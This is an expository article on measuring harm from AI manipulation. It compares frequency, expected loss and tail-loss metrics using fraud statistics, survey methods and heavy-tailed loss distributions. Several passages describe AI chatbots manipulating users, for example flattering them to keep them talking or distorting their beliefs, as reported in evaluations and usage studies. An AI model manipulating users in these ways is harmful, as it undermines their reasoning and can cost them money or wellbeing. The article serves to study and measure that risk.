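# Measuring harm from AI manipulation by frequency, size of loss or worst losses

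## What does it mean to count manipulation harm in three ways?

AI manipulation occurs when an AI system influences a person by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. People now ask chatbots for advice on money, health, politics and relationships, and some of the companies that build them test how far their models can change what users believe and do. The results help show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a company's safety framework requires further assessment or safeguards. To compare a model with another model or with a threshold, an evaluator has to summarize a very large number of conversations in one or two numbers.

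Other kinds of risk are commonly measured in three ways. Frequency is the number of harmful events in a period, or the share of exposed people who suffer harm. Expected loss is frequency multiplied by the average size of a loss, which gives the average loss per person exposed. Tail loss is the size of the rarest and largest losses, usually the average of the worst 1% or 5%. These figures can rank the same models in opposite orders, even when calculated from the same information. Kaplan and Garrick, in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), described a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence. Any single number leaves out part of that list, and frequency leaves out all the consequences.

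### Manipulation, persuasion and two kinds of harm

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Its two main forms are manipulation and rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making in the process.

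Other definitions depend on secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone "without their full awareness or understanding". That leaves out nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes are commonly called manipulation even though they are hard not to notice. A definition based on weakened reasoning can cover both open and hidden manipulation, but its boundary is still unclear. A graphic warning about smoking works on the emotions and may carry no new information, yet few would call it manipulative. Real conversations also mix manipulation with rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who, in the same session, cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body. Unclear cases matter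 most when measuring frequency, because each one adds one to the count however little harm it did.

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage to a person's autonomy when something bypasses their reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm is the harm that follows from the changed belief or action, such as lost money, worse health or a bad choice. Either can occur without the other. For example, good arguments may persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, causing outcome harm without process harm if the child has an allergy that the person couldn't have known about. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses the opposite case, in which a man manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to stay away from an abusive partner. She is better off, though an honest way of helping her would have been preferable.

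El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm and that rational persuasion never does, though both can lead to outcome harm. Some philosophers don't accept that manipulation always does. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. Shlomo Cohen, whose broad definition of manipulation includes much of what people ordinarily do to smooth over social situations, denies that it is typically bad. On views like these, counting manipulative tactics is not enough to count harms.

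The two kinds of harm also require different evidence. A reader can look for process harm in a transcript, where the tactics are visible. Identifying outcome harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) discusses one such test, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Advice to track calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and push another, already underweight, into danger, though the two transcripts might be nearly identical. The size of process harm is also hard to measure. One can count how often a model tries to frighten people into a decision, but there is no obvious way to say that it bypassed one person's reason twenty times as much as another's. Expected loss and tail loss therefore apply mainly to outcomes.

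### From contact to loss

A loss through manipulation comes at the end of a chain. A person has contact with a model. In some conversations the model makes an attempt to manipulate. Some attempts succeed, in that the person changes a belief or does something they would not have done. Some of those successes lead to a loss, and the loss has a size, its severity. In symbols:

frequency = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(loss, given success)

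expected loss = frequency × average severity

Here frequency is the share of contacts that end in a loss. Tail loss is the average of the largest losses at the end of the chain. Calculating it requires the full set of losses, sorted by size, and can't be done by multiplication.

Tests of AI models mostly examine the earlier links. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work, and belongs to the attempt stage. Efficacy is how far people change their beliefs or actions compared with a control group, and covers attempt and success together. Neither measure can replace the other, because the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success in Google DeepMind's human study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026).

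Large-scale data from real use also tend not to show the loss. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that an exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study mainly measured the potential for distortion, because a chat log seldom shows what the user did next. A rate that low can still affect many people. At one in a thousand, 100 million conversations would contain 100,000 severe cases, and the data would not show how many led to a loss or how large the losses were.

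Fraud researchers have also measured how often contact leads to engagement, and engagement to loss. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Of these people, 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had engaged and lost money. Both steps varied greatly with the route of contact. Among people contacted by phone, 39% engaged and 11% lost money; on social media, 91% engaged and 53% lost money. So a little over a quarter of those who engaged by phone lost money, against well over half of those who engaged on social media. Everyone in the sample had chosen to report a scam, so the percentages do not describe all the people scammers contact.

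The Bureau's educational foundation puts the links together in a single index. The BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026) ranks scam types by this formula:

risk index = exposure × susceptibility × (median loss ÷ overall median loss) × 1,000

Exposure is the share of all reports that concern the scam type, susceptibility is the share of those reports that include a loss, and the median loss is calculated only from reports with a loss. Online purchase scams made up 28.4% of consumer reports in 2025, and 89.3% of those reports included a loss, with a median of $68. Investment and cryptocurrency scams made up 1.4% of reports, and 77.4% of those included a loss, with a median of $5,000. Online purchase scams had about 23 times as many reports with a loss, but investment scams come first on the index, with 564.7 against 185.4.

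This index is close to an expected loss, but it uses the median loss instead of the mean, so it does not reflect how large the worst losses are. Among the top tenth of investment cases by loss, the median loss was $82,100, and the index would be the same if every loss in that group were ten times larger.

The index also shows that "magnitude" is ambiguous. It can mean loss per victim, which divides the total among the people who lost something, or loss per person exposed, which divides it among everyone who had contact. The BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust's overall median loss of $93 is a per-victim figure. Only 39.8% of reports included a loss, so the median across all reports is zero. A claim that one model does harm of greater magnitude than another means little unless it specifies which group the loss is measured across.

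### Three models in three orders

Suppose that three models each hold 100,000 conversations, every one with a different person, and that money is the only thing anyone can lose.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who lose money | 2,000 | 200 | 1 |
| Loss per victim | $50 | $1,000 | $150,000 |
| Total loss | $100,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Frequency (share of conversations) | 2% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
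| Expected loss per conversation | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Largest single loss | $50 | $1,000 | $150,000 |

Model A is the worst by frequency, with ten times as many victims as B and two thousand times as many as C. B is the worst by expected loss, and A is the mildest. C is the worst by largest loss, which exactly reverses the order by frequency. The ranking by magnitude also depends on how magnitude is defined, since C has by far the highest loss per victim but the second-highest loss per person exposed.

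These rankings are all valid, but they differ in which harms they treat as equal. Ranking by frequency counts a $50 loss and a $150,000 loss as one event each. Ranking by expected loss counts 3,000 losses of $50 as exactly as bad as one loss of $150,000, although each $50 loss is an annoyance and the $150,000 may be somebody's retirement savings. Ranking by largest loss counts only the person who lost the most.

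The ranking by tail loss also depends on where the tail begins. The worst 1% of each model's conversations is 1,000. For model A, each of them costs $50. For model B, 200 cost $1,000 and the other 800 cost nothing, for an average of $200. For model C, one costs $150,000 and 999 cost nothing, for an average of $150. So B ranks worst on the usual 1% measure, and C comes second despite its catastrophic case. C ranks worst only when the tail shrinks below 150 conversations, or 0.15% of the total. At 0.1%, it averages $1,500 against $1,000 for B. If the evaluator instead takes the worst 1% of victims, C ranks worst by a wide margin, since its only victim lost $150,000. To catch events as rare as C's, an evaluator needs a cutoff about as rare as the events.

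### Fraud as a comparison

Fraud is useful here mainly because it is manipulation with a recorded loss. Scammers use recognisably manipulative tactics. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, people who lost money were more likely than those who engaged without losing any to say that the scammer had seemed official, that they had felt under time pressure, or that the person had intimidated them. Those answers correspond to trickery and pressure, two of the main ways philosophers define manipulation. Fraud cases also involve real losses in a common unit, which tests of AI models mostly lack, and it is simple to say what would have happened without the fraud, because the victim would still have the money. Where criminals use AI to run scams, the comparison is direct, but the records seldom show that AI was used because people who report a scam often cannot tell.

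The comparison with fraud is weaker when no criminal is involved. A fraudster wants the victim's money, but a chatbot may manipulate people without anyone intending it, for instance because its developer trained it to keep people talking and flattery worked. Some philosophers hold that manipulation requires intent; others think that carelessness about how one's influence works is enough. A definition based only on the effect on a person's reasoning can leave that dispute open, but intent probably also affects the pattern of losses. The BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust observes that high-volume scams reach many people and take money from a smaller share of them, while "high-touch" scams reach fewer people, who are more likely to lose money and to lose more of it. This is presumably in part because a criminal's time is limited. A model can hold long, attentive conversations with many people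 at once, so frequency and severity might rise together in a way that data on human fraudsters would not predict. Equally, its manipulation might not be aimed at anyone's savings, in which case very large financial losses could be much rarer than in fraud.

Money is also a poor unit for much of the harm, even in fraud. DeLiema and colleagues cite earlier work in which 65% of fraud victims reported at least one serious non-financial harm, such as stress or health problems. For AI systems, El-Sayed and colleagues list physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy harms alongside economic ones. Sharma and colleagues describe some users who sent personal messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it because the words were not their own. A measure of financial losses would record zero harm for these users, and for the 30% of scam targets who engaged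 with a fraudster but lost no money.

Such users also may not come forward. A fraud victim may eventually notice that the money is gone, but users gave the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged a higher share of approving ratings than usual. Some harms have no identifiable victim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the risk that manipulative content could wear down public trust in information. That would harm everyone a little, so loss per victim couldn't be calculated because there would be no distinct group of victims to count.

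## How do fraud researchers count victims?

Fraud researchers count victims either by surveying a sample of the population or by counting complaints sent to an official database. Most victims never tell any authority. A survey can reach them, but even a large one covers only tens of thousands of people. A database can hold millions of reports, but only from people who chose to come forward.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main national consumer protection agency, runs a database called Consumer Sentinel. It received more than 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025). The FBI runs another database for internet crime, which receives a few thousand complaints a day. Such databases count reports rather than people. One victim can file several reports, even about the same incident, as Langton, Krebs and colleagues point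 out in *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey* (2023).

Surveys and databases can also show different trends in fraud. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, a face-to-face household survey, estimated 4.2 million fraud incidents in the year to March 2025, up 31% on the year before. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported that offences recorded by Action Fraud, then the public reporting service, fell by 4% over the same period. In the year to June 2026 both rose, the survey estimate by 11% to 4.5 million and direct reports by 15% to 348,944. But complaint counts can rise without any increase in fraud. The ONS attributed some of the growth in reports to a better reporting system, and reports passed on by one industry body rose by 79%, mainly because of closer work with its members.

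### Incidents, victims and time

Crime researchers split frequency into incidence, the number of harmful events, and prevalence, the share of people harmed. *Mass-Market Consumer Fraud in the United States* (Anderson, 2019) reports both for the FTC's fourth survey of frauds that sellers promote over wide areas. Interviewers telephoned 3,717 adults in mid-2017 and asked about 19 specific frauds and two general ones over the past year. The results implied 40.0 million victims, or 15.9% of adults, and 61.8 million incidents. Victims of fraudulent weight-loss products averaged about 1.5 incidents each, compared with 1.1 for victims of fake computer repairs.

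Prevalence and incidence differ because some people are scammed more than once. More than half of the victims in the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) had experienced repeat scams. Prevalence counts each of these people once. Incidence counts every scam, but 1,000 incidents could mean 1,000 people harmed once or 50 people harmed 20 times each.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident when a scam lasts for months. A man who sends 20 payments to someone he believes is his girlfriend is one victim, but his payments could count as one incident or 20. In the fraud supplement to the main US crime survey, interviewers asked only about the most recent incident of each type of fraud. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) then allowed for repeats by adding an average loss for victims who had experienced the same type more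 than once. In a complaint database, the man's romance scam would count as two cases if he and his daughter each reported it.

Researchers who test AI models face the same choice, since a person may talk to a chatbot every day for months. The rates per message, per conversation and per user could all differ. The example of models A, B and C avoided this problem because each conversation was with a different person.

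Most fraud surveys cover the previous 12 months, but respondents sometimes include older events by mistake. This error, which survey researchers call telescoping, inflates the count. The main US crime survey corrects for it, but Morgan notes that the fraud supplement did not. A 12-month question also doesn't produce a figure for one particular year. The ONS estimate for the year to June 2026 covers crimes from July 2024 to May 2026, because someone interviewed in July 2025 was reporting crimes since July 2024.

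A longer recall period should raise prevalence, but other differences between surveys can hide the effect. Langton and colleagues list a 2012 US survey in which 11.0% of people had been fraud victims at some point in their lives. In the FTC's 2011 survey, 10.8% had been victims in a single year.

### Attempts, losses and refunds

If researchers count scam attempts, almost everyone is a victim. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a US poll, 92% of adults said they encountered scam attempts at least once a month. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's survey of 3,110 US adults found that in the past year 82% encountered a scam, 43% interacted with a scammer and 9% lost money or data. A headline could give any of these three figures as the share of Americans affected by scams.

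The Global Anti-Scam Alliance surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 markets for *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025) and found that 57% had experienced a scam in the past 12 months and 23% had lost money. The Alliance's *State of Scams in Europe* (2026) puts the share who lost money or data at only 6%. The two reports cover different countries, and the Alliance introduced a new method for its 2026 reports, so the lower figure is not evidence of a fall. In the United States, Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance surveyed 5,173 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling and found that 6% had personally fallen victim to a scam in 2025.

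Complaint databases include attempted scams as well as losses. About four in five reports of imposter scams in 2025, in which a criminal poses as a bank, a government agency or someone else the target might trust, recorded no loss. Even so, people reported losing $3.5 billion to these scams that year, according to the FTC (2026). A high number of no-loss reports may be good news if it means that people are recognising scams and reporting them.

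The count also depends on whether it includes victims who were refunded. Of the 4.2 million incidents in the Crime Survey for the year to March 2025, about 3 million involved a loss, and in 2.1 million of those the victim got all the money back. That leaves roughly 900,000 incidents, about a fifth of the total, in which the victim lost money and did not get all of it back.

Much of the headline figure isn't manipulation. In 79% of incidents the victim and the offender had no contact, often because someone had used the victim's card or bank details. A thief who uses a stolen card number has not influenced its owner's reasoning, though incidents without contact can involve deception, as when a person pays a fake online shop. When Langton and colleagues removed identity theft from the Crime Survey's 2017 figures, prevalence fell from 6.4% to 1.5%.

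### How far the definition moves the result

The US fraud supplement shows especially clearly how definitions affect prevalence estimates, because Morgan calculated prevalence in five ways from the same interviews. In late 2017, about 51,200 adults answered questions about seven types of fraud, including fake charities, false debts and romance scams, and only completed frauds counted.

| Who counts as a victim | Share of adults | Number of people |
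|---|---|---|
| Anyone who said yes to a screening question | 1.60% | 3.9 million |
| Those who also did not get their money back | 1.25% | 3.0 million |
| Those who did not get it back and considered it fraud | 0.95% | 2.3 million |
| Those who did not get it back and had tried to | 0.95% | 2.3 million |
| Those who had tried and saw no chance of getting it back | 0.78% | 1.9 million |

The last two definitions add their extra conditions only for some types of fraud. Morgan's main results use the 1.25% definition. Almost a quarter of the people who met it did not think they had been victims of fraud, which suggests that asking people whether someone has manipulated them would miss many cases.

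The choice of definition can also affect which type of fraud looks more common. On the broadest definition, prize and grant fraud had more victims than charity fraud, 406,000 against 342,000. Excluding people who got their money back puts charity fraud ahead, 342,000 against 264,000. These differences are small enough to be chance, but evaluators comparing models could easily see a similar reversal if a looser definition of harm adds more cases to one model than to another.

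The difference between surveys is much larger. For almost the same period, the FTC's survey found a prevalence of 15.9%, nearly 13 times Morgan's figure. This is partly because the FTC included bills for things people had never agreed to buy, and partly because it set a lower threshold for fraud. The survey counted as a victim anyone who bought a product promising easy or substantial weight loss and lost less than half the weight they expected. By that definition, weight-loss products were the most common specific fraud, affecting 2.6% of adults. Some of those buyers had surely been given a false promise, but others may have had unrealistic hopes.

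The designers of the US supplement tried to exclude such cases. In early tests, people reported legitimate investments that had lost money, and fast food that didn't look like the picture. Repeated rewording reduced these false positives, but the new questions may also have missed real victims. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics, which ran the survey, had expected about 12% of people to be victims and found 1.2%. Langton and colleagues suggest that the broad opening questions may have been too vague to jog people's memories, or that a survey about crime may have discouraged people from mentioning fraud. They could not establish which survey was more accurate.

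Across the 14 other sources compared, prevalence ranged from less than 0.1% to 21%. The two highest figures came from surveys that each covered a single type of fraud, one investment fraud and the other fake technical support, although one might expect surveys covering more types to find more victims.

Typical losses differed much less, with a median of $100 per incident in the FTC's survey and $200 per victim in Morgan's. This makes sense if most of the cases a broad definition adds involve small losses.

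### Older people lose money less often, but lose more

Which group appears worse affected can depend on whether researchers measure frequency or severity. In the FTC's complaint data for 2024, people aged 60 and over reported losing money at a lower rate per capita than younger adults, but the median loss among those who lost money was higher, at $900. For people aged 80 and over, it was $1,650, the highest of any age group.

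A government that could protect only one group would choose younger adults if it went by frequency, but older adults if it went by severity or expected loss. Older people are about three in ten American adults, but they reported 42% of the losses for which the FTC knew the person's age. They were also nearly twice as likely as younger adults to report a loss of more than $100,000.

About 74% of older people's fraud reports recorded no loss. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses, more inclined to report a scam that cost them nothing, or both. Being more willing to report failed scams would explain the many no-loss reports, but not why older people reported fewer losses.

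Surveys, which don't depend on who complains, give some support to the pattern. Anderson found that 22.0% of people aged 35 to 44 had been victims, against 7.9% of those aged 75 and over. Morgan found no significant difference by age. Neither survey found that older people were victims more often overall, but they can be more frequent victims of particular frauds. In the complaint data, people over 60 were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a technical support scam.

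Surveys may also miss some of the older people who lose the most. The US supplement excluded people in institutions and did not accept answers given on someone's behalf. The Crime Survey leaves out care homes. In the FTC's data, someone else filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000.

### The case for frequency

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to prefer frequency, and the main one is statistical. When victims are rare and the sample is random, the standard error, as a share of the estimate, is approximately:

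frequency: 1 ÷ √k

expected loss: √(1 + c²) ÷ √k

Here k is the number of victims in the sample, and c is the standard deviation of their losses divided by the mean. With 400 victims, the standard error of frequency is 5% of the estimate, whatever the size of the losses. If c is 5, the standard error of expected loss is about 25%, and the researcher would need 26 times as many victims to reduce that to 5%.

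A survey can measure the frequency of fraud well while providing almost no information about some of the worst cases. The US supplement's 95% confidence interval for prevalence ran only from 1.13% to 1.36%, but its sample contained ten or fewer victims of investment fraud, too few for Morgan to give a separate figure for their losses. The FTC's survey left out investment fraud, which was the costliest type in the FBI's complaint data for 2025, with losses of $8.6 billion. Similarly, the ONS prefers police records for robbery because the Crime Survey finds too few victims to give a steady estimate.

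A narrow confidence interval also doesn't show whether the definition is right. The FTC and the Bureau of Justice Statistics each had enough victims for a fairly precise estimate, yet one estimate was 13 times the other.

Frequency works better for tracking change, provided that the survey questions stay the same. The Crime Survey's fraud estimate rose by 34% between the year to March 2017 and the year to June 2026. In its *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, accepts that the headline figures are comparable over time. But the survey's response rate fell from 64% before the pandemic to 42% in the year to March 2023, and the ONS reports a preliminary rate of 48% for its latest full survey year. The US supplement doesn't provide a trend yet, since 2017 is still the latest year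 listed on the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supplemental Fraud Survey (SFS)* page.

This is a reason to run the same fixed test on every AI model and to trust the differences between their rates more than any single rate. The differences could still mislead if the models cause different kinds of harm and the test detects some kinds more easily than others.

There is also a moral argument for frequency, at least when it is measured as prevalence. Prevalence counts every victim once, so a rich person's large loss cannot outweigh the losses of many poorer people. It can also include harm that a refund doesn't undo. Victims in the Crime Survey reported an emotional effect in 71% of fraud incidents, including many in which they presumably got their money back. But prevalence also gives mild cases the same weight as severe ones. The most common emotion in the survey was annoyance, and when interviewers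 asked about other kinds of effect, victims reported none in 40% of incidents.

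## How are fraud losses spread among victims?

A small share of fraud victims bears most of the losses. Of the people in the FTC's database who reported losing money to fraud in 2024, 13% lost $10,000 or more, and their losses made up 93% of the total. Losses under $1,000 came to $154 million, about 1% of the total.

The pattern is similar among older people. In 2025, 6% of victims aged 60 and over lost $100,000 or more, and they accounted for 70% of their age group's losses of about $3 billion, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), which summarises the FTC's October 2026 report to Congress. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) gives about 123,000 loss reports from this age group, which makes the mean loss about $24,000. The median was much lower, at about $900, according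 to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026). The 6,769 people who lost $100,000 or more lost about $310,000 each on average, and everyone else lost an average of roughly $8,000.

Large losses also account for most of the recent growth. The FTC's counts of reports from people aged 60 and over show how much faster the large cases have increased:

| Reported loss | Reports in 2020 | Reports in 2024 | Increase |
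|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | 39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | 183% |
| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | 351% |

Over these four years the number of loss reports rose by 59%, but the money lost rose by 300%, so frequency alone would have shown only a moderate increase. The median can mislead too. Between 2024 and 2025, total losses rose by 25% and the number of loss reports rose by about 12%, while the median loss stayed at about $900. Multiplying frequency by the median loss would therefore have shown only about half of the growth.

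The largest losses tend to come from particular types of scam and methods of payment. Investment scams cost older people more than $1 billion in 2025, over twice as much as any other type. Older victims most often paid by credit card, but Money Talks News notes that the largest totals went through bank transfers and cryptocurrency, which can empty an account in a few steps. In imposter scams, criminals often persuade people to "protect" their savings by moving them. Combined losses among older people who lost more than $100,000 to these scams rose from $55 million in 2020 to $445 million in 2024, according to the FTC.

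Complaint data may exaggerate how concentrated losses are, because people who lose a lot are probably more likely to report it. But surveys also find mean losses several times the median.

### The Pareto distribution

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large losses are common enough to make up much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of victims who lose more than a given amount x is:

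P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^a, for any x of at least m

Here m is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail index. Each time x doubles, the share of victims who lose more than x falls by the same factor, 2^a, whether x goes from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. Human height, by contrast, roughly follows a bell curve, and hardly any adult is twice as tall as another. A lower tail index means the share falls more slowly, so the tail is heavier.

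Three other formulas follow from the first. The mean and the top share require a tail index above 1:

mean = m × a ÷ (a − 1)

median = m × 2^(1/a)

share of losses borne by the top fraction p of victims = p^(1 − 1/a)

With a minimum loss of $1,000, a modest change in the tail index has these effects:

| | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1,590 | $1,780 |
| Mean loss | $3,000 | $6,000 |
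| Victims who lose over $100,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Share of losses borne by the top 1% | 22% | 46% |

The typical victim loses 12% more in the second case, but the mean loss doubles. Two scams with these distributions would look much the same to a researcher who interviewed a few dozen victims of each.

Losses are also unequal within the tail. For any level x in the tail, people who lose more than x lose an average of x × a ÷ (a − 1), where a is the tail index. With an index of 1.5, those who lose over $100,000 lose $300,000 on average, and those who lose over $1 million lose $3 million. With an index of 1.2, the averages are $600,000 and $6 million.

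If the tail index is 2 or less, the variance of the losses is infinite. If it is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite. Actual losses are always finite, so in practice an infinite mean describes data whose average doesn't settle down as more cases come in, because every so often a new loss is large enough to push it up again. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) accept that the world contains a finite amount of money, but defend these models because they often fit real losses better than the alternatives.

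### Why surveys of people can miss the losses

Even a random sample that represents a population well can give a poor estimate of its losses. Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with household wealth in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. The richest 1% of US households own about a third of the wealth, and the bottom 90% own another third. A random sample of 1,000 households would include about 900 from the bottom 90% and about ten from the top 1%, so the estimate of the top group's wealth would depend on about ten answers.

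Fraud is harder to survey because most people in the sample have no loss to report. If 2% of people are victims, a survey of 1,000 people will include about 20 victims. If their losses were as concentrated as US wealth, the top 5% of victims would bear about 48% of the losses. Since 5% of 20 victims is one person, nearly half of the estimate would come from a single interview.

Florêncio and Herley measure concentration with an exponent that describes the density of losses at x. The tail index describes the share of losses above x and is one lower, so their figure of 2.32 for US wealth is a tail index of 1.32. The losses they examined were more concentrated than US wealth. A 2007 phishing survey by Gartner, a research firm, found a mean loss of $857 and a median of $200, which corresponds to a tail index of about 1.13. In complaints to the FBI's internet crime database, the mean was $5,580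 and the median $575, for an index of about 1.05. If these losses follow a Pareto distribution, the top 1% of victims bore 59% of the total in the Gartner survey and 78% in the FBI complaints.

Scaling a sample up to a whole country makes the problem worse. In a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate, whether the claim is true, exaggerated or a typing error.

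Such errors do not cancel out, because an understated loss can't fall below zero but an overstated one has no upper limit. In the FTC's 2006 survey of identity theft, which reached 4,917 people, researchers discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion. One described the theft of intellectual property worth $999,999, which wasn't identity theft. The FTC's estimates from three such surveys were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. These swings seem more likely to come from very noisy estimates than from a collapse and recovery in identity theft within four years.

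False answers usually push a survey's average up, but chance more often pushes it down, because most samples miss the largest losses. In the example with a tail index of 1.2 and a true mean of $6,000, about one victim in 250 loses more than $100,000, and these victims bear 40% of all losses. A random sample of 100 victims has a 67% chance of including none of them, in which case the sample mean will be around $3,600. If the sample includes one, the mean will be around $9,600. So two careful surveys of the same fraud could easily produce estimates that differ by a factor of nearly three.

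The usual standard error of expected loss depends on c, the standard deviation of losses divided by their mean. When the tail index is 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite and the value of c measured in a sample tends to grow with the sample's size, so enlarging the sample reduces the error more slowly. Making the typical error ten times smaller would ordinarily take 100 times as many victims. With a tail index of 1.5, it would take about 1,000 times as many, and with an index of 1.2, about a million times as many.

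One solution is to look for large cases deliberately. For the US wealth survey, researchers interviewed 3,824 randomly selected households and added 438 from two much richer groups. A fraud survey could do the same only if researchers could identify in advance who was likely to have lost a lot. A complaint database already contains thousands of large losses, so chance affects its results much less, but they still depend on who reports and whether their reports are accurate.

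Florêncio and Herley conclude that no one should have any faith in the cybercrime surveys they reviewed. That is fair for estimates of total losses, but too harsh for estimates of frequency and median loss, which a single enormous answer barely affects. Frequency estimates are more vulnerable to false reports. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the apparent victims are not victims.

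### Do fraud losses really follow a Pareto distribution?

Concentrated losses may instead follow a lognormal distribution, the main alternative to a Pareto distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. This distribution tends to arise when a loss is the product of many separate factors, such as a victim's savings, the share the scammer asks for and the number of times the victim pays. A lognormal distribution can be extremely unequal, but its mean and variance are always finite. Over a limited range, it can closely resemble a Pareto distribution.

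The choice of distribution matters most for the worst cases. A lognormal distribution can have the same median of $1,780 and the same mean of $6,000 as the Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.2. Under the lognormal, the 1% of victims with the largest losses would bear 22% of the total, compared with 46% under the Pareto. About one victim in 40,000 would lose more than $1 million, compared with one in 4,000. Two analysts could therefore agree on frequency and expected loss but disagree by a factor of ten on how often losses that large occur.

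This weakens some of Florêncio and Herley's figures. They name both distributions as candidates, but calculate the top 1%'s share of losses from the mean and median by assuming a Pareto distribution. With a lognormal distribution, the same means and medians would give the top 1% about 27% of the losses in the Gartner survey instead of 59%, and about 42% in the FBI data instead of 78%. Their main argument still holds, because a sample with only 20 victims would provide little information about the top 1% under either distribution.

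The FTC's figures for older people allow a rough check of whether fraud losses follow a Pareto distribution, which has the same tail index at every level of loss. In the 2024 reports, the implied index is only about 0.3 from the median loss of $900 up to $10,000. It is about 0.7 from $10,000 to $100,000, based on the 24,804 older people who lost $10,000 or more and the 5,125 who lost over $100,000. Losses above $100,000 averaged about $318,000, which implies an index of about 1.5. The tail gets thinner as losses get larger, so no single Pareto distribution fits the whole range.

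A lognormal tail also gets thinner, but apparently not fast enough to match the data. A lognormal distribution matched to the median and the share of losses above $10,000 would put about 7% of victims above $100,000, while the actual figure was 4.7%. These calculations use only a few rounded numbers from people who chose to report, so they can't establish the true shape of the distribution. But they suggest that extending either curve from ordinary losses would overestimate the number of very large ones.

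Some of the spread probably comes from combining very different types of scam. *Clean Up the Mess* (2024) classified 2,319 reports of cryptocurrency abuse from the Better Business Bureau's scam database. The average loss overall was about $13,000 and the median was $500. But the average was $38,279 for romance scams and $19,382 for investment scams. The median for fake giveaways was $20, and none of the 104 reports of sexual extortion included a loss. A change in the mix of scams could therefore change the shape of the overall distribution even if no type of scam became more harmful.

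Researchers usually avoid fitting the whole distribution and estimate the tail index from the largest losses alone. The most common method, the Hill estimator, takes the k largest losses and compares each with the smallest of them:

1 ÷ a = average of ln(loss ÷ smallest of the k largest losses)

The estimate depends on k. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of cases and looking for a range of k over which the estimate barely changes, but some datasets have no such range. In the FTC data for older people, starting at $10,000 would give a much lower index than starting at $100,000.

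Tests of fit are also easy to misread. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) examines attacks on cryptocurrency systems and finds that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses. It fits a power law, the family that includes the Pareto distribution, and treats a p-value below 0.001 on a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test as confirmation. That test normally measures how far the data depart from the fitted curve, so a very small p-value is evidence against the power law. The losses are still highly concentrated, but the test does not support the claim that they follow a power law.

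### How large can a loss get?

A person can't lose much more than they own and can borrow. Even a high limit can lower the mean loss substantially. In the Pareto example with a tail index of 1.2, a limit of $1 million per victim would affect only one victim in 4,000, but would reduce the mean from $6,000 to about $4,740. It would also make the standard deviation finite, and c would be about 5. If the limit were $10 million, c would be about 12, and a researcher would need about five times as many victims to estimate expected loss with the same precision.

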